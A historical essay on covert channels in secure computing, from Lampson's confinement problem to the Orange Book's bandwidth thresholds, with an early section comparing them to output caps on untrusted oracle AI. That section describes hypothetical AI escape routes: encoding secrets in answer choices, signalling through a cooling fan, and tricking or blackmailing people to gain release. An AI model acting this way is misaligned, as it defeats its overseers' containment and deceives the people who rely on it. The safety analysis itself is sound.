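# Covert channel bandwidth limits in computer security as a precedent for restricting AI output

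## Covert channels, bits and question-answering AI

A covert channel is a path through which a program can pass information in violation of a computer system's security policy, using something that was not meant to carry messages. Engineers have worked on covert channels since the early 1970s, mostly to protect classified data on shared computers. They closed the channels they could, and when closing one would have severely impaired the system, they settled for slowing the channel to a few bits per second. Since about 2012, some AI safety researchers have proposed a similar-looking remedy for a powerful AI that nobody fully trusts, which is to let it only answer questions and to limit how much information its answers can hold.

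### A program that works for someone else

In 1973 Butler Lampson, a computer scientist then at Xerox, named the confinement problem, which is how to run someone else's program on private data so that it cannot pass the data to anyone but its caller. For example, a firm that uses a stranger's payroll program has to give it the salaries. The program may print correct payslips and also send the salaries to the person who wrote it. The firm would probably never find out, because a leak, unlike a wrong payslip, causes no visible error.

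A program of this kind is a Trojan horse. The *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (US Department of Defense, 1985), the "Orange Book" standard for rating secure computers, defines a Trojan horse as a program with a useful function, real or apparent, and additional hidden functions that exploit the authority of whoever runs it. The standard's example is a program that secretly copies a sensitive file for its creator. Nobody has to break in, because if the accountant may open the salary file, so may any program the accountant starts.

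### Multilevel systems and the trusted computing base

The defense agencies behind much of the early research had multilevel systems in mind. A multilevel system is a single computer that holds data of several classifications, such as Secret and Unclassified, and serves users with different clearances at the same time, while keeping each user from accessing data above their clearance.

The machine relies mainly on two rules. A program running at the Secret level may read data at that level or below, and it may write only to places at that level or above. The writing rule guards against Trojan horses. A cleared officer has no wish to copy a Secret file into an Unclassified folder, but a program that the officer runs might do it unasked. The machine therefore applies the rule to every program, whatever the user wants. Bell and LaPadula, two researchers at the MITRE Corporation (a non-profit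 that does research for the US government), put these rules into mathematical form in the 1970s.

Most ordinary computers let a file's owner decide who may read it. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor 1993) points out that covert channels hardly matter on such machines. (Virgil Gligor was the main author of this guide, which the US National Computer Security Center published to explain the Orange Book's requirements.) A Trojan horse can give the file away through an ordinary request to the operating system, which cannot tell whether the user wanted that. Covert channels become worth studying only when the system blocks such direct leaks.

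The trusted computing base, or TCB, is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security policy to hold. Everything outside it can be untrusted. Gligor notes that most application programs on such systems are untrusted, and that running them without undue loss of security is one of the main reasons for building a TCB.

The trusted computing base (TCB) is also the source of covert channels, which *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes as typically side effects of TCB software that is working properly. The TCB divides disk space, memory and processor time among all users, cleared and uncleared, so what one program takes affects what remains for another. A Trojan horse at the Secret level can therefore signal to an accomplice program at the Unclassified level by varying how much it uses. The paper observes that a malicious person with a high clearance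 can give the secrets away directly, without a covert channel, so the concern is an untrusted program run by an honest person.

### Storage channels and timing channels

In a storage channel, the sender changes some state of a shared system and the receiver reads it. For example, two colleagues whose employer forbids them to communicate could pass a yes or a no through a meeting room's calendar if they agreed on a code beforehand. One either books nine o'clock on Tuesday or leaves it free, and the other sees only whether the slot is taken.

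In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Jonathan Millen recalls a mundane example from a meeting at MITRE about an experimental multilevel system. The designer explained that a high-level program could signal to a low-level one by using up the disk quota. To send a 1, the high-level program fills the remaining space; to send a 0, it leaves some free. The low-level program then tries to store something and sees whether the attempt fails. Millen had just finished proving that the core of the system satisfied the Bell and LaPadula rules, and he found the news "profoundly disturbing". His proof was correct, but the programs could pass information this way without reading or writing any file that the rules put off limits to them.

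In a timing channel, the receiver gets information from when things happen or how long they take. Two tenants whose flats share a water pipe could use one if the upstairs tenant either ran a bath at eight o'clock or did not, and the downstairs tenant timed how long a kettle took to fill. Gligor describes the equivalent on a computer with one processor, which can run only one program at a time. The sender and receiver agree on a series of moments, and at each one the sender runs if the next bit is a 1 and stays idle if it is a 0. The receiver tries to run at the same moments and can tell from its own delays what the sender did.

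The line between storage and timing channels is less firm than these examples suggest. Gligor finds no fundamental difference in theory and keeps the distinction only for consistency with the Orange Book. A storage channel becomes a timing channel if its two programs coordinate by a clock instead of leaving each other "ready" markers. Millen jokes that experts could not agree on how to classify one well-known channel, which worked through the movement of a disk's arm.

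Engineers can often design a covert channel out of a system, but doing so has drawbacks. Giving each classification level its own fixed share of disk or memory removes the signal that comes from competing for space, but it may also waste capacity and slow everyone down. The processor channel is harder to remove because, as Gligor explains, channels of that sort appear under any design in which programs at different levels share the hardware. Engineers therefore turned to limiting the speed of such channels.

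The meaning of "covert channel" has changed since Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), which sorts leaks into storage, legitimate channels and covert channels. Lampson's legitimate channels are outputs that the program is allowed to produce, such as a bill, in which it can hide extra information. For example, a charge of 40.17 instead of 40.12 might mean something to the program's owner. He uses "covert" only for things not intended to carry information, such as the program's effect on how busy the machine is, so his covert channels exclude storage channels. Later writers count both storage and timing channels as covert, which is now the standard usage, and they classify a message hidden in a permitted output as "information hiding".

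### Bits, rates and totals

Limiting a channel requires measuring the information it carries, in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities, such as a fair coin toss. A choice among four possibilities takes two bits, because two yes-or-no questions settle it, and a choice among eight takes three. In general, a choice among N possibilities carries at most log₂ N bits, where log₂ N is the power to which 2 must be raised to give N.

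A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, an answer picked from ten options at most 3.32 bits, and an answer picked from 1,024 options at most 10 bits. Free text can carry far more. A 500-character reply using only the 26 letters and the space is one of 27⁵⁰⁰ possible replies, so it could carry up to about 2,400 bits.

An answer chosen from N options carries the full log₂ N bits only when all the options are equally likely. If the reader was already 90% sure that the answer would be yes, a yes-or-no answer carries a little under half a bit on average. Security engineers still use the maximum, because whoever writes the Trojan horse also chooses the encoding and can pick one that uses all the options equally often. Bits measure how many messages can be told apart, not how important they are, so "the attack is today" and "the canteen is open" can each be one bit.

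In this literature, the bandwidth of a reusable channel is the most bits per second that it can carry. Radio engineers use the word for a range of frequencies, measured in hertz, and Gligor admits that the security usage is "an abuse of terminology". The stricter term is capacity, the highest rate at which information can pass without errors. Capacity is usually lower than the raw speed of signalling. If a sender can signal one bit every fifth of a second, the raw speed is five bits per second, but other programs also use the processor and will garble some of the signals. The sender then has to add redundant bits so that the receiver can correct the errors, which leaves fewer bits per second for the message.

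The amount of information a covert channel leaks is its bandwidth multiplied by the time it stays open. Millen gives the example of a 512-bit encryption key, which he suggests is probably the most valuable information its owner has. A channel running at one bit per second would leak the whole key in under nine minutes. In a day it would leak 86,400 bits, or about 10,800 characters of ordinary text. A slow channel is still safer than a fast one if the secret is a large archive, or if someone is likely to notice the leak within the hour, but its low speed does very little to protect a short secret.

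The total also grows with the number of channels. Combining several channels, or many uses of one, is called aggregation. A sender and receiver spend some of their effort staying synchronized, and Gligor explains that a group of channels can share that effort. He adds that when several sender-receiver pairs run at once on different processors, analysing each channel separately is not enough to find their combined maximum. The Defense Department nonetheless expressed its numeric limits of the 1980s as rates, in bits per second.

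### Oracle AI and the output cap

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. It has no robot arm, bank account or internet connection.

An output cap limits how many bits one answer, or all the answers together, may carry. Babcock's slides *The AGI Containment Problem* discuss how to contain an untested and possibly superintelligent AI. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do most of what people can do with their minds.) They describe the strictest form of cap, which is to ask only a few multiple-choice questions so that there is "no room to hide messages or tricks". Babcock lists this among the expensive strategies, which seems right, because one can learn so little from a few multiple-choice answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI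 Oracles*, call an AI under such a restriction a low-bandwidth Oracle, and their most extreme version answers a single question with yes or no.

Limiting an AI to a fixed set of options caps the total information in each answer, not the rate at which it is sent. With ten options per question, an answer carries at most 3.32 bits whether it takes a second or a week. If people can keep asking, the answers add up, and a hundred such questions allow up to 332 bits. The overall amount is limited only if there is a cap on all the answers together.

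A cap on an AI's output might guard against two different dangers. One is leakage, in which an answer carries out a secret. For example, an AI that has read a company's confidential designs could choose between two equally good answers to a harmless question using a code that an outsider understands. The employee who passes the answer on would then leak the information unknowingly. The other danger is manipulation, in which an answer leads its reader to do something harmful. This needs no accomplice or hidden message, because the plain meaning of the words causes the harm. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that even a perfectly confined AI could affect the world through its answers. It might trick, bribe or blackmail people into giving it more control, or give advice with side effects that lead to its release. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* adds traps and dependence on the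 machine to the list, though it still rates oracles as strictly safer than AIs that can act freely.

Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in their guidelines for software that confines an AI during tests, likewise list information leakage and social engineering (manipulating people) as separate threats. A cap on the AI's output limits both, because it leaves fewer bits for hiding a message and fewer words for persuasion.

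A limit on the length of an AI's answers does not block other channels out of the machine. IAI's *The AI containment problem* gives the example of an AI that controls its processor's cooling fan and uses it to send Morse code. That would be a covert channel in the original computer security sense.

People compare the two fields because both face a similar problem. Someone wants the useful output of a program they cannot trust, and because blocking all output would make the program useless, they consider limiting it. Some work on AI borrows explicitly from computer security. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, named the "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem", and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, restates Lampson's problem for AI agents and argues that a limit on leaked bits need not limit the harm they do.

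## The confinement problem and the first searches for leaks, 1973–1983

Lampson's note fills three pages of the October 1973 *Communications of the ACM*. He calls the untrusted program the service and whoever runs it the customer. He assumes that an operating system can stop the service from reading or changing anything the customer has not given it. The service can still do its job badly or leak the customer's data to the service's owner. Lampson sees no general technical way to prevent bad performance short of certifying programs, so he writes about leaks, where he thinks technical safeguards have some hope of working.

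Confinement in his sense guarantees that no program, whoever wrote it, can leak while confined. A program that works unconfined may fail once confined, and the system may halt one that tries to escape.

### Seven leaks

The list of possible leaks begins with obvious ones. If the service keeps memory between calls, it can return the data the next time its owner calls it. It can write the data to a permanent file in the owner's directory. It can create a temporary file, which a system could hardly forbid, and let the owner read it before the job ends and the file disappears. Or it can send the data through the system's ordinary messaging facility to a program the owner is running.

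The remaining leaks take more ingenuity. The service can encode data in its bill, because the owner has to get a copy. It can open and close files in a pattern that the owner's program detects. It can also vary the load it puts on the machine, for instance by switching between calculation and disk access, while the owner's program measures how fast the system responds. This last channel is noisy because other programs also affect the speed, but Lampson pointed out that noise does not prevent the leak. Encodings from information theory can get a message through however small the service's effect on the system, provided the effect is not zero, though the message may take a long time. He credited the file and system-load leaks to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories.

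Lampson divides the leaks into three classes. The bill is a legitimate channel, the load on the system is a covert channel, and the other five leaks use storage. By storage he means anything the supervisor (the core of the operating system) maintains that the service can change and an unconfined program can read, which includes much more than the contents of files.

### A message sent with file locks

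In the file example, the service needs only permission to read. Many systems prevent one program from writing to a file while another is reading it, so the owner's program gets an error if it tries to open a file for writing while the service has it open for reading. The service can therefore send a 1 by keeping the file open and a 0 by keeping it closed. The owner's program reads each bit by trying to open the file for writing, and closes it at once if the attempt succeeds.

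One file is not enough for a stream of bits. If the owner's program finds the file open twice in a row, it cannot tell whether the service has sent two 1s or is still sending the first. Lampson's scheme therefore uses three files, named *data*, *sendclock* and *receiveclock*, and goes through the same steps for every bit:

1. The service opens *data* for a 1 or closes it for a 0. It then opens *sendclock* to show that the bit is ready.
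2. The owner's program keeps testing *sendclock*. When it finds the file open, it tests *data*, records the bit and opens *receiveclock* to acknowledge it.
3. The service finds *receiveclock* open and closes *sendclock*.
4. The owner's program finds *sendclock* closed and closes *receiveclock*. Once the service detects this, both programs are ready for the next bit.

The contents of the three files never change, so inspecting them afterwards would reveal nothing. Lampson proposed that the supervisor copy a file when someone tries to write to it while a confined program is reading it. The confined program continues with the copy, and the writer cannot tell that anyone had the file open. In *Multics Technical Bulletin 696*, engineers on Multics, a large time-sharing system with a strong security design, later described the file lock and the full disk as the "classic" storage channels.

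### Rules for a confined program

Lampson first requires a confined program to be memoryless, so that it keeps nothing from one call to the next. He thought most existing systems could enforce this easily. He then adds a rule he calls total isolation, which forbids the confined program to call any other program. Together, the two rules are enough to guarantee confinement.

He also calls this rule "quite impractical", because a program on a shared computer depends on the supervisor for nearly everything, including opening a file. The file-lock leak shows that an innocent-looking request to the supervisor can carry a message. Forbidding explicit requests would not be enough, because the supervisor also acts without being asked, moving data between memory and disk or giving another program its turn on the processor. The system-load leak works through those actions.

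His next rule, transitivity, is less strict. A confined program may call another program if that program is also confined or if the customer trusts it. The supervisor cannot be confined, so the customer must trust it not to leak the data or help a confined program leak it. The supervisor must therefore block every path that a confined program might use to leak data. Lampson thought that blocking the storage paths was fairly straightforward and that the hard part was identifying all the kinds of storage a supervisor provides.

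Lampson proposes masking for both legitimate and covert channels, so that the customer, not the service, determines what goes into them. For covert channels he adds enforcement, in which the supervisor makes the program's behavior match what the customer specified, perhaps by slowing the program down or making needless disk requests. If the disk is equally busy whatever the service does, disk activity carries no information to the owner's program. Lampson calls enforcement "conceptually straightforward" but concedes that it may be expensive.

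### The bill, and a cheaper alternative

The bill is the closest thing in Lampson's note to a capped answer from an AI. The service has to produce it and the owner has to see it, so the customer cannot block it. Lampson writes that suitably restricting the form of bills can reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits".

He does not calculate how much information a bill could leak, but the limit is easy to work out. A bill that consists only of an amount from $0.00 to $999.99 has 100,000 possible values, so it can carry at most about 16.6 bits. A bill with room for free-text remarks could carry thousands. If the owner may charge only whole dollars from $0 to $99, the limit falls to about 6.6 bits per bill, though twelve monthly bills could together carry about 80 bits.

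Lampson says that reducing the leak to zero "requires more far-reaching measures", by which he means masking. The customer would calculate the bill himself. Lampson admits that this seems absurd at first sight, but says that industrial purchase orders work this way. The seller publishes the prices, the buyer calculates the total, and the seller may reject the order. A trusted intermediary could do the calculation automatically. Even this arrangement could leave a small gap, which Lampson does not discuss. If the service may refuse a job after reading the data, and the service's owner learns of the refusal, the decision to accept or refuse can leak up to one bit.

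Lampson also anticipates later practice at the end of his discussion of covert channels. Enforcement may cost too much, so he suggests bounding the channels' capacity as a cheaper alternative "if the customer is willing to accept some amount of leakage". He does not say how to measure the capacity or how much leakage would be acceptable.

Restricting the bill limits how much information one permitted message can hold, whereas bounding a covert channel limits how fast a forbidden signal can transmit information. The output caps that researchers have since proposed for AI resemble the restricted bill, and that work takes some of its vocabulary from Lampson.

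### Closing the storage channels

Steven Lipner, who, like Bell and LaPadula, worked at MITRE, treated storage and time separately in *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975). His approach to storage was to prove that an operating system prevents borrowed programs from writing information anywhere a formally stated security policy forbids. For example, a file lock that an Unclassified program can detect counts as Unclassified storage, so a Secret program may not set it.

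Lipner thought systems could close storage and legitimate channels with minimal effect on efficiency, according to a passage from the paper quoted in *Confinement*, a set of course slides (Hook, 2009). This was too optimistic as a general claim.

Lipner had written that either of two rules would solve the confinement problem for storage. One was the Bell and LaPadula rule against writing to a lower level. The other was the "high water mark", under which anything a program creates gets the classification of the most secret thing the program has read. Before Lipner had presented his paper, Jerome Saltzer of MIT showed in an informal working paper, *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975), that the high water mark opens a channel of its own. If less classified programs can detect new files that they cannot read, a confined program can send a 10-bit message by creating between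 0 and 1,023 files for an accomplice to count. Saltzer thought that the Bell and LaPadula rule avoided the problem because it appeared to prohibit creating anything that a lower level could detect.

But that rule protects only what the designers have treated as storage. The full-disk leak that startled Millen got past it because a disk quota is not a file and nobody had given it a classification. Gligor, citing later work by Richard Kemmerer, explains that covert channels use variables that people do not normally regard as data, and that these variables often cannot have a fixed classification. The secrecy of a disk's free space, for example, depends on who used it last.

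Some storage channels are also hard to close once people depend on the feature that causes them. Gligor gives the example of a directory of Secret files inside an Unclassified directory. In Unix, a user cannot delete a directory unless it is empty. An Unclassified program can therefore learn whether the Secret directory is empty by trying to delete it, and a Secret program can send a bit by adding or removing a file. Multics let users delete directories along with their contents, so it did not have this channel. Changing Unix to match would have closed the channel, but existing programs might depend on the rule against deleting non-empty directories.

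### Virtual time

The remaining channels were harder to close. Lipner traced them to the way the program and its author perceive time, and he suggested a scheme for closing them. Such a scheme would naturally use virtual time, in which a program's clock advances only as the program does its own work.

For example, take a loop that needs one second of processor time. On an idle machine it finishes after one second, and on a busy machine perhaps after two. A real clock shows the difference, and so reveals whether another program has been active. A virtual clock shows one second in both cases. (Engineers later tried a milder remedy, fuzzy time, which keeps the real clock but blurs it slightly.)

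Virtual time has to cover more than the clock, because a receiving program could also compare its progress with a disk that turns at a constant speed, or print a character for a person with a wristwatch to time. A thorough system must also stop one program's activity from affecting when another program runs or when its output appears. The simplest way is to give each classification level fixed turns on the processor and leave the processor idle when a level has nothing to do. If the Secret level has half of the turns but no jobs to run, half of the machine's capacity is wasted while Unclassified jobs wait.

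Lipner concluded, as quoted by Hook, that closing the covert channel "seems to impose a direct and unreasonable performance penalty". He used "covert channel" in Lampson's narrow sense, which excludes storage channels. Lampson had acknowledged that enforcement might take substantial computing resources. If Lipner was right that the penalty was unreasonable, limiting the channel's capacity was the only practical option for computers whose users had to share a processor.

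### Demonstrations on Multics and KVM/370

On the Multicians website, Tom Van Vleck, a Multics engineer, recalls telling a colleague, Bob Mullen, in about 1976 that timing channels were too slow and noisy to matter. A few days later Mullen showed him two programs running on the large Multics system at MIT. The second program typed out whatever one typed into the first, a few seconds later.

The programs communicated through memory, with the sender either reading or not reading certain pages of a public library file. The system keeps recently used pages in memory, so when the receiver read the same pages, a quick reply meant that the sender had just used them, and a slow one meant that the system had to fetch them from disk. Under average load, the programs occasionally fell out of sync and the receiver printed an X in place of a letter. The programs still sent text at about the speed of a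 teletype, a typewriter-like terminal, although the two men never calculated the bandwidth.

Mullen told Van Vleck that the noise did not matter, since suitable coding would get comparable speeds out of many other shared resources. Lampson had made this point in theory, and the programs demonstrated it on a busy computer. Both programs used only permitted operations. The sender read a public file, and the receiver read the same file and checked the clock. Van Vleck concluded that any resource the system shares out dynamically is a channel, because whether one program has to wait may depend on what another does. He considered having the system return false clock values, but objected that this would restrict what programs could do and add complexity.

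Van Vleck preferred to examine programs for Trojan horses before letting them run on classified data, so that a Secret user could run only programs certified for Secret. Lampson had mentioned certification only in passing, and it works only if the examiner can recognize a Trojan horse in the code. Van Vleck thought that checking an application for illegal signals should be easier than the checking engineers already had to do on the core of the operating system.

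KVM/370 was an attempt to use virtual machines for stronger separation. IBM's VM/370 software divided one mainframe into several simulated computers. In 1977, Schaefer, Gold, Linde and Scheid described how to adapt such software to protect classified data, using a small trusted component to control access to critical resources.

Even there, two virtual machines could communicate through the processor. *Communication Between Virtual Machines Using the CPU* (Bishop, 1999), an entry in a vulnerability database, traces the first known report of this channel to the 1977 paper. The scheduler gave each virtual machine a turn and skipped any that did not need the processor, so the others got the spare time. Each virtual machine could also read the actual time and work out how much processor time it was receiving. One machine could therefore signal to another by using its turns or leaving them unused.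 The only fix Bishop lists is to share no resources among virtual machines, which would defeat much of the purpose of running them on one computer.

Schaefer also came up with the disk-arm channel that Millen jokes about. A disk's arm moves the reading head between the inner and outer tracks, and a system can reduce this movement by serving the nearest request first. A sender can leave the arm near one edge or the other. The receiver then requests two items, one near each edge, and sees which arrives first. The channel was hard to classify because the receiver needs only the order of the replies, not a clock.

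### The shared resource matrix

By the end of the 1970s, people had found most of these leaks through ingenuity or luck. In 1983 Kemmerer, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, published a systematic way to search. An analyst makes a table that pairs every operation a program can request from the trusted computing base with every attribute of a shared resource that those operations can read or modify. The analyst writes R where an operation reads an attribute and M where it modifies one.

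Here is a small matrix for an imaginary system in which the operating system regularly publishes a status page for all users:

| Operation | File lock | Free disk space | Status page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a file | R, M | | |
| Close a file | M | | |
| Create a file | | R, M | |
| Delete a file | | M | |
| Update the status page | | R | M |
| View the status page | | **R (indirect)** | R |

"Open a file" gets an R under "File lock" because it fails when another program holds the lock, which reveals the lock's state. It also gets an M because it sets the lock when it succeeds. An analyst who thought only about data would probably miss the R, because receiving an error message does not look like reading.

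The analyst next looks for indirect reads, a step mathematicians call taking the transitive closure. Someone who views the status page reads only the page, but the operation that updates the page first reads the free disk space and writes the page accordingly, so the viewer also learns something about the free space. The analyst adds the R in bold to record this and repeats the process until no new entries appear. The added entry identifies a leak that would remain even if a designer had already hidden the "disk full" error from Unclassified programs, because those programs could still learn about the free space from the status page.

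The analyst then examines every column that contains both an R and an M, and asks whether a program at one level could modify the attribute while a program at a lower level reads it. As Gligor describes the method, the analyst labels each possible path L if the two programs may legally communicate anyway, N if the receiver could not get useful information, S if the sender and receiver are the same program, and P if the path is a potential covert channel. In the example, the lock and the free space both get a P, because a Secret program can hold an Unclassified file open for reading and can fill the disk.

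Finally, the analyst looks for a practical way to exploit each potential channel, including how the two programs would stay in step and reset the attribute for the next bit. Some channels turn out to be unworkable.

The matrix appealed to practitioners because it does not require a formal mathematical description of the system. Millen recalls that it was "better liked" than the flow-analysis tools of the time because people could use it with only a summary of the commands, though he adds that nobody recommended working from a summary alone.

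### Whether anyone can find every channel

Lampson had written that the number of possible channels in a supervisor is surprisingly large, "but certainly not infinite", and that its designers must list and block them all. He also thought it unlikely that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. His own list contained the possibilities he had thought of.

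Kemmerer's matrix comes close to answering him. If the list of operations and attributes is complete and every R and M is correct, any channel that works through a listed attribute will show up as a column with both letters. But the method cannot guarantee that the list is complete. An attribute that nobody listed has no column, so the analyst will miss any channel that works through it, and a Trojan horse can still use that channel.

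Gligor reports a comparison of two analyses of the same three internal variables of the Xenix file system. The first applied the matrix using only the reference manuals. The second used an automated tool on the source code of Secure Xenix. The first analysis missed about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. Even for operations found in the manuals, the tool supplied more than half of the R and M entries.

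Working from source code is better but laborious. A different method of code analysis took two programmer-years on Secure Xenix when done by hand. Source code analysis also leaves out the hardware, and Gligor wrote in 1993 that analysts had done little practical work on hardware. The channels that Mullen and Schaefer used depended on the speed of disks and processors, which a list of software variables may not include.

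Information-flow analysis, which developed over the same period, is more mechanical. Its tools treat each statement in a specification as a movement of information. For example, "a := b" moves information from b to a, so a must be at least as highly classified as b. The tools try to prove that every such movement obeys the rules, and flag any they cannot prove.

Most of the flags were false alarms. On SCOMP, a secure computer made by Honeywell, one tool left 68 formulas unproven, of which 14 corresponded to real covert channels. Another tool flagged 117 illegal flows in a program of about twenty lines, and all but one were false. False alarms wasted time, but the more serious problem was that the tools examined specifications rather than code. In SCOMP, a significant amount of the code, including code for auditing, debugging and measuring performance, had no counterpart in the formal specification,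 and any of it might have contained a channel.

Goguen and Meseguer took a different approach in 1982. They defined what it means for one program to have no influence on another, so that one could prove the absence of channels without listing them. Let w be any sequence of inputs to the system that ends with an input from program Y, and let Y(w) be the output that Y then receives. Let w/X be the same sequence with all of program X's inputs deleted. X does not interfere with Y if, for every such w,

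Y(w) = Y(w/X).

In other words, Y gets the same output it would have received if X had done nothing. The disk quota fails this test. If X fills the disk and Y then tries to create a file, Y gets an error, but if X's inputs are deleted, the attempt succeeds.

The proof is as rigorous as Lampson could have asked for, and it covers channels nobody has thought of. But it concerns an abstract machine, and it covers only what the machine's definition includes in Y's output. If the definition includes the text of each reply but not how long the reply takes, a system could pass the test and still have Mullen's page channel. Millen considers the restriction to abstract machines the main drawback of such models. To apply them to a real system, an analyst must specify exactly what each program can observe, and a bad choice produces false alarms again.

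## The Orange Book's bandwidth thresholds, 1983–1985

Lampson had suggested limiting a channel's capacity where closing it was impractical, but he did not say how much leakage a customer should accept. The Orange Book gave rough figures, in bits per second, in a short guideline near the back, separate from the requirements that a computer had to meet.

### What the standard was for

The Orange Book grew out of an effort to decide which shared computers could be trusted with classified data. A task force under the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, took up the question in 1967 and published its report in 1970. The National Bureau of Standards held workshops on evaluating computer security in 1977 and 1978, and MITRE then drafted evaluation criteria. In January 1981 the Pentagon formed a Computer Security Evaluation Center, later renamed the National Computer Security Center.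 The center issued the first edition of the Orange Book on 15 August 1983.

The criteria set out the security features manufacturers should build into commercial products. They also gave defense agencies a common measure for comparing those products and wording to put into purchase contracts. In December 1985 the Department of Defense reissued them as a standard. The military departments, the defense agencies, the major commands and the offices of the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to use it whenever they evaluated the technical security of a system that handled classified or other sensitive information.

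Compliance with the standard was voluntary for manufacturers. A manufacturer that wanted a rating asked the center for an evaluation, usually after informal advice during the design stage. The evaluators received the source code, the design documents and access to a working system. They ran the manufacturer's tests and devised at least fifteen more for a system in division B, or twenty-five for one in division A. They then published a report and added the product and its rating to the Evaluated Products List.

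Before a rated machine could hold secrets, an official responsible for the installation still had to approve it, taking into account its users, data and physical security. Guidance from the Department of Defense (1985), issued that June, set the minimum class according to a "risk index", which measures the gap between the lowest clearance among the users and the highest sensitivity of the data. There is no gap if everyone on a Secret system has a Secret clearance. A system that holds Top Secret files and has some users with no clearance has a large gap and needs a higher class.

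### The classes and their covert channel duties

The ratings run from division D, the lowest, to division A. Divisions C and B contain numbered classes, and each class includes the requirements of the ones below it.

| Class | What it adds | Required search for covert channels |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing (for systems that fail the higher classes) | None |
| C1 | Users can control who has access to their files | None |
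| C2 | Individual logins and an audit trail | None |
| B1 | Classification labels, and mandatory rules for reading and writing | None |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy, with the rules extended to every resource that programs can reach | Storage channels |
| B3 | A trusted computing base (TCB) small and simple enough to analyse thoroughly | Storage and timing channels |
| A1 | No new features, but a formal specification and proofs about the design | Storage and timing channels, using formal methods |

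Mandatory rules begin at B1, but manufacturers don't have to look for covert channels until B2. A manufacturer could therefore earn a B1 rating for a machine that stopped Secret programs from writing Unclassified files, without checking whether those programs could signal by filling the disk.

At B2, the developer must make "a thorough search for covert storage channels" and measure or estimate the maximum bandwidth of each one found. The standard does not explain how to measure or estimate bandwidth, and more exact methods of calculating it came later in the decade.

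B3 drops the word "storage" from this requirement, so the search also has to cover timing channels. One example is the processor channel, in which one program signals to another by running or staying idle. The developer of a B3 system had to find this channel and work out how fast it could carry information, while the developer of a B2 system could ignore it.

At A1, the developer must use formal methods in the analysis. The developer writes a specification of the TCB in a mathematical language and searches it for illegal flows, as the flow-analysis tools of the time did. Informal techniques are acceptable for identifying timing channels. The standard lists fuller treatment of timing channels as an area for systems beyond A1, and it describes most of the improvements for those systems as "beyond current technology". A1 also requires the developer to justify leaving any identified channel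 in the system, which B2 and B3 do not. The description of A1 does not define what counts as a justification.

All three classes also require the TCB to be able to audit events that a program might use to exploit a storage channel. For the full-disk channel, such an event might be a failed attempt to create a file. An administrator who saw thousands of these failures in an hour, all from one program, would have reason to investigate.

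B3 and A1 also require the system to watch for a build-up of security events that may signal an imminent violation, and to alert the security administrator automatically when the count passes a threshold. *DoD Standard 5200.28*, a summary of the differences between the two editions, shows that the 1985 edition added a requirement that the system take the least disruptive action to end the events if they continue.

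The audit requirement covered only storage channels, even in the classes where developers had to search for timing channels. The developer of a B3 system therefore had to find and measure the processor channel, but the system did not have to record the channel's use.

The documentation requirements are similar in all three classes. In the design documents, the developer must report what the search for covert channels found and what restricting those channels would cost in other respects. These documents must also list the auditable events and give the bandwidth of any known storage channel whose use the audit trail cannot detect. The standard therefore allows for some undetectable storage channels, provided the developer discloses their bandwidth. The test documents must show how well any methods for reducing channel bandwidth worked.

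The developer has to search for covert channels, measure and document them, audit their use and, at A1, justify them. None of these duties limits how fast a channel may be.

### Three rates

The thresholds are in section 8 of the standard, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, which is less than a page long. Its stated purpose is to give system developers "an idea of just how high a 'high' covert channel bandwidth is". The thresholds probably date from 1983, because the summary of the 1985 changes lists none in this section. It does list changes to the next section, on how many classification levels a system should support.

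Under the guideline, a covert channel's bandwidth is "high" if it exceeds 100 bits per second, and multilevel systems should not contain such channels. Channels with a maximum bandwidth below 1 bit per second are acceptable "in most application environments". Wherever possible, the TCB should also be able to audit the use of any channel that may exceed 0.1 bits per second.

The table below converts each rate into a daily total, assuming the channel runs continuously at full speed. It also shows how long Millen's 512-bit encryption key would take to leak.

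| Rate | Meaning in the guideline | Total in a day | Time to leak a 512-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | "High" above this rate | 1.08 megabytes | About 5 seconds |
| 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings below this rate | 10.8 kilobytes | About 8.5 minutes |
| 0.1 bits per second | Auditable, where possible, above this rate | 1.08 kilobytes | About 85 minutes |

At one byte per character and six characters per word, counting the space, the daily totals are about 180,000, 1,800 and 180 words. In a day, a channel could copy out a long novel at the top rate and a longish paragraph at the bottom rate.

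The three rates create four bands, although the guideline does not list them that way. A channel above 100 bits per second should not exist. A channel between 1 and 100 is neither "high" nor generally acceptable. It may remain if removing it would slow the system too much, but administrators should then be able to audit it. A channel between 0.1 and 1 is acceptable in most settings but should still be auditable where possible. The guideline makes no recommendation for channels below 0.1.

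Each rate applies to a single channel. The guideline sets no limit on the combined rate of a system's channels, or on the total that may leak in a day or a year. Ten channels of 0.9 bits per second would each count as acceptable, though a Trojan horse able to use them all at once might pass as much as 9 bits per second.

### Guidance or requirement

The standard states its requirements in Part I, usually with "shall". The guideline is in Part II, "Rationale and Guidelines", and uses "should". On the wording alone, no class sets a maximum bandwidth, and a system could be approved with channels faster than 1 bit per second. The guideline allows for this, since it says that eliminating all such channels may be "impractical" in some systems.

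Some evidence supports giving the numbers more weight. The covert channel requirements in Part I refer to the guideline, and the standard's introduction describes section 8 as guidance on "expectations" for developers. A manufacturer who submitted a machine with a channel of several hundred bits per second could reasonably expect the evaluators to object. But the requirements set no numeric limit, so the evaluators would have needed another basis for refusing the machine.

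Gligor's later guide for developers and evaluators lists handling channels under a well-defined policy as one aim of covert channel analysis. It cautions that some of its recommendations go beyond the standard, and that only the standard determines whether a system complies.

The phrase "most application environments" also leaves open which environments 1 bit per second would be too much for. The center's evaluators rated products without considering where customers would use them, so they could not settle this for a particular site. The official who approved each installation had to decide.

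### The reasons given

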